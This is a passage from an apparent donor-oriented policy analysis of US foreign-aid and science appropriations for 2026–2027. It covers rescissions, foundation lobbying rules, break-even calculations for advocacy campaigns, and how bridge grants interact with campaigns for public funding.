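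The November elections will probably help. From January, Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Patty Murray, who is in line to run the Senate Appropriations Committee, wants to leave the 2027 spending decisions to the new Congress. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes, and Trump can veto whatever they pass. A final deal near 2026 levels seems more likely than one near the president's request, but a large increase for global health would be surprising.

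### Why an appropriation may not restore a program

First Focus says that $8 billion and then $5 billion in foreign aid was cancelled in 2025. Both figures are about right, but the two cuts were made in different ways. In July, Congress passed the Rescissions Act, which cancelled about $9 billion. About $1.1 billion of that was for public broadcasting, and the remaining $7.9 billion or so was for foreign aid.

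Congress never approved the second round. In late August the president asked it to cancel $4.9 billion, so close to the end of the fiscal year that the money could expire before Congress had to respond. This tactic is called a pocket rescission, and the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, considers it illegal. The two rounds totaled about $13 billion, more than the $9.8 billion Congress itself cut from the 2026 budget.

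USGLC also reports "as much as $8 billion" in 2025 rescissions, but that figure covers only three development accounts. It probably counts both rounds for those accounts, so it doesn't reliably confirm the first number.

The administration also let other aid money expire unspent, though First Focus gives no total. So even if a campaign had persuaded Congress to approve funding that year, the administration might not have spent it.

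Staffing is the other obstacle. For 2026 Congress cut the account that paid for USAID's staff and operations by $1.6 billion, or 93%, because the agency no longer exists. It also cut the State Department's staffing and operations account by 1%. The State Department took over most of USAID's programs but got no extra money in that account for people to run them.

Congress tried to make its 2026 decisions harder to ignore. In earlier years, the amounts for many health programs appeared only in an explanatory statement, which accompanies a bill but isn't law. The new foreign affairs law requires the administration to provide "not less than" the amounts in the tables of its explanatory statement. The law that funds CDC has a similar clause. According to Federal Budget IQ, the law that funds NIST requires agencies to give 45 days' notice of layoffs and to get approval from the appropriations committees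 before moving money out of a listed program.

These floors are an improvement, but somebody has to enforce them. In September 2025, the Supreme Court let the administration withhold aid money, and its brief order suggested that aid groups probably couldn't enforce appropriations through that kind of lawsuit. If that view holds, enforcement falls mainly to the GAO and Congress, which can retaliate in the next budget. According to Akin, Murray and her House counterpart, Rosa DeLauro, are expected to insist on limits to pocket rescissions in any final deal for 2027.

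One of the new safeguards, a one-year limit on the money for Gavi and CEPI, could backfire. USGLC says the limit is meant to speed up spending, but a shorter deadline also makes it easier for the administration to delay until the money expires. The administration had only until September 30 to commit the 2026 contribution to CEPI.

### What US foundations may legally do

Many foundation officials are nervous about lobbying. The rules are strict, but they allow more than people often assume. For tax purposes, lobbying means trying to influence legislation, including appropriations bills. A private foundation that spends money on lobbying owes a 20% tax on the amount. A manager who knowingly approved the spending can owe 5% personally, up to $10,000. The penalties rise steeply if the foundation doesn't correct the mistake. In practice, private foundations don't lobby for their grantees' budgets.

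Foundations can pay for research, including research that takes a side. A foundation could fund a study of how many outbreaks American-supported laboratories detected, and the study could conclude that Congress should restore the money. The study would have to present the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own view, and it couldn't directly urge them to call their representatives. Foundation staff can also testify or give technical advice if a congressional committee asks in writing.

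A private foundation has more freedom when it gives to public charities, which, unlike foundations, can lobby within limits. Under the formula that most lobbying charities would choose, a charity that spends $2 million a year may use up to $250,000 for lobbying, and the limit rises with its spending to a maximum of $1 million. A foundation can give such a charity general support, which is money for any of its work, as long as the two don't agree that the grant is for lobbying. It can also fund a specific project up to the cost of the parts that aren't lobbying. If a $1 million project includes $200,000 of lobbying, the foundation can safely give up to $800,000.

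Wealthy individuals have the most freedom to fund lobbying because they can give to 501(c)(4) social welfare organizations, which may lobby without limit. These gifts aren't tax-deductible, so they cost the donor more than charitable gifts of the same size.

Under the tax rules, trying to influence decisions by the executive branch isn't lobbying, because those decisions aren't legislation. This rule gets little attention but may be the most useful one at the moment. Without lobbying, a private foundation can press the State Department to spend money that Congress has already appropriated, and can pay for lawsuits or for analysts who track where the money has gone. Since the administration has been the main obstacle in foreign aid, a cautious foundation can work on much of the problem without trying to influence an appropriations bill.

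### The break-even point

Suppose Congress is deciding whether to restore $300 million in funding for outbreak detection. A donor could give $1 million directly to a laboratory or spend it on a campaign to restore the funding. The campaign's expected gain is $300 million multiplied by the increase in the chance of restoration, so it would match the direct grant if it raised that chance by a third of a percentage point. Raising the chance from 40% to 41% would produce an expected gain of $3 million, three times the direct grant.

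That sounds like a bargain, but it treats an appropriated dollar as equal to a donated one. The agency may not spend all the money, and it may spend some of it on things the donor cares less about. The increase in probability that a campaign needs is

A ÷ (L × s × v)

where A is the cost of the campaign, L is the size of the line, s is the share that the agency actually spends and v is the value of a government dollar compared with a dollar given directly. If the agency spends 70% of the money and each of those dollars does half as much good, the campaign has to raise the chance by 0.95 points, nearly three times as much.

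However, a successful campaign can secure funding for more than a year. Congress funded 2025 with a full-year extension of 2024 levels, and 2027 has started at 2026 levels. If a restored budget line survived for three years, the requirement in the second example would drop back to about a third of a point.

The size of the line matters at least as much. Without any of these adjustments, a $1 million campaign would have to achieve the following:

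| What the campaign is for | Amount at stake | Increase in probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| The increase requested for the AI institute | $17 million | 5.9 points |
| The former US contribution to CEPI | $100 million | 1 point |
| The example above | $300 million | 0.33 points |
| The State Department's global health security line | $616 million | 0.16 points |
| The gap between the 2026 level and the 2027 request for the main global health account | $4.3 billion | 0.02 points |

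The campaign in the last row needs only about 1 chance in 4,300 of success. But HIV groups, churches, vaccine makers and large charities already campaign to close that $4.3 billion gap, so another $1 million may change nothing. Campaigning for a small budget line needs to have a larger effect, although fewer people are already working on it.

The AI institute is a good example. A 6-point increase is a lot to ask, but several powerful people already want to give the institute more money, including the president's science adviser. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House science committee, said in June that he supported authorizing more than $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This support makes more funding likelier, but a campaign adds little if Congress was going to approve it anyway. A campaign might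 achieve more on details that are still undecided, such as a proposed cap on how many technical experts the institute can hire. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to remove the cap and then withdrew it.

Campaigners for the institute may do better to ask Congress to make it publish its assessments, with exceptions for classified material, than to ask for more money. This would cost almost nothing and address the institute's most serious loss. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, so members of Congress have some reason to listen.

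### Why the effect is hard to measure

No one can check whether a campaign raised the chance of winning funding by as much as a third of a percentage point. If the chance were 50% without the campaign, an experiment would need about 350,000 budget decisions with the campaign and another 350,000 without it to detect an effect that small reliably, and Congress considers only twelve spending bills a year.

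Advocates therefore have to judge their success by other means. The simplest is to compare what Congress passed with what the president requested, but this probably overstates their effect, because Congress was likely to reject most of the cuts anyway. For 2026, Congress passed $20.4 billion more than the request. If campaigners had spent $10 million between them and took credit for the whole difference, they would have earned more than $2,000 for every dollar. But soon after the request came out, Federal Budget IQ forecast that Congress would drastically scale back the president's proposed 22.6% cut to non-defense spending. The House then passed the foreign affairs bill by 341 votes to 79, according to USGLC. With a margin that wide, a campaign is unlikely to have decided the vote, though it could have influenced the amounts that the committees set beforehand.

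A comparison with the previous year can mislead just as badly. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) led a coalition letter in favor of more money for NIST. ARI's statement on the 2026 bill mentions the letter just before noting that NIST's budget rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion. ARI doesn't claim to have caused the increase, but a donor skimming the statement could easily think it did. According to NIST's own figures, from Gates and Szakal, $663 million of the $690 million increase went to local projects requested by individual members of Congress. Money for NIST's laboratories fell by $13 million, and the AI institute got the same $10 million as before.

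For the same reason, it can be unfair to blame advocates when funding is cut. In April 2026, a letter asked the leaders of the House appropriations committee to fully fund NIST's AI work (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026)). The House bill then cut funding for NIST's laboratories by 14%. It's impossible to tell from the final figure whether the letter failed or prevented a larger cut.

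Specific requests are easier to assess. First Focus and several faith-based organizations asked Congress to restore the Orphans and Vulnerable Children program, a part of the American effort against HIV that the administration had ended. Neither the bill nor the accompanying statement mentions the program, as First Focus acknowledges. This account is more useful to a donor than a claim to have helped save $20 billion, because the donor can check whether the program appears in the law.

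Before making a grant, a donor could ask a budget analyst with no stake in the campaign to predict how much money the program will get. The donor could also ask the advocates which clause they expect to change and which legislators they expect to persuade. One result would prove little, but after ten campaigns the donor would have some idea whether the advocates tend to win more money than the analysts predict.

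### Whether a donor can do both

The tax rules allow a foundation to pay a laboratory's staff and also give general support to a charity that lobbies for the laboratory's budget. The two grants serve different purposes. Even if Congress passes a generous 2027 bill in March, the State Department still has to issue the awards, and a team without a bridge grant could have broken up by then.

Bridge grants and campaign grants can make each other more valuable. In the earlier bridge example, rebuilding a team would cost $20 million. If a campaign raised the chance of renewed public funding from 40% to 50%, it would add $2 million to the expected savings from the bridge. A campaign for the whole budget line would do this for every team on the line. Bridge grants can help the campaign in turn, because if all the teams have broken up, it may win an appropriation that nobody can use quickly.

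The main worry is that if private donors rescue programs, Congress won't see the damage from the cuts and so won't act. So far the damage has been visible. Private donors rescued only about 2% of the cancelled USAID programs, and the Ebola epidemic in Congo has been front-page news for months. Visible harm also doesn't reliably bring money back. First Focus estimates that ending the orphans program left 6.6 million children and caregivers without its help, and Congress still didn't restore it.

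Malaria programs kept running and did better. Private donors guaranteed funding for malaria campaigns in 2025, US funding for them returned, and Congress then kept the malaria budget line at $795 million. But malaria work was popular with both parties and the administration was willing to keep it, so its survival probably had little to do with the guarantees. The two cases are too different to show that rescuing a program helps a campaign for public money, but they do count against the idea that letting a program collapse is a good way to get it funded.

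A program that is still running is also easier to campaign for, because a member of Congress can visit its laboratory and hear from the director what it found last month. This matters more now that good data are harder to get. The administration has stopped routinely publishing results from its HIV program, according to Think Global Health, which warns that supporters in Congress will find it harder to judge what the money achieves. A bridge grant could require the laboratory to publish its own figures and list the work it had to stop, so that the damage from the cuts stayed visible while the rest of the work continued.

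Paying for part of a program can give a private foundation more freedom to talk to the government. The lobbying rules have an exception for programs that a foundation and the government fund jointly, or might later fund jointly. Foundation staff can discuss such a program with officials without the foundation owing the tax on lobbying, as long as they don't use the conversation to lobby on other legislation. A foundation that covers a third of a laboratory's costs can therefore explain to congressional staff what the other two-thirds would buy. If it had let the laboratory close, it would have to rely on the narrower exceptions for research and invited testimony.
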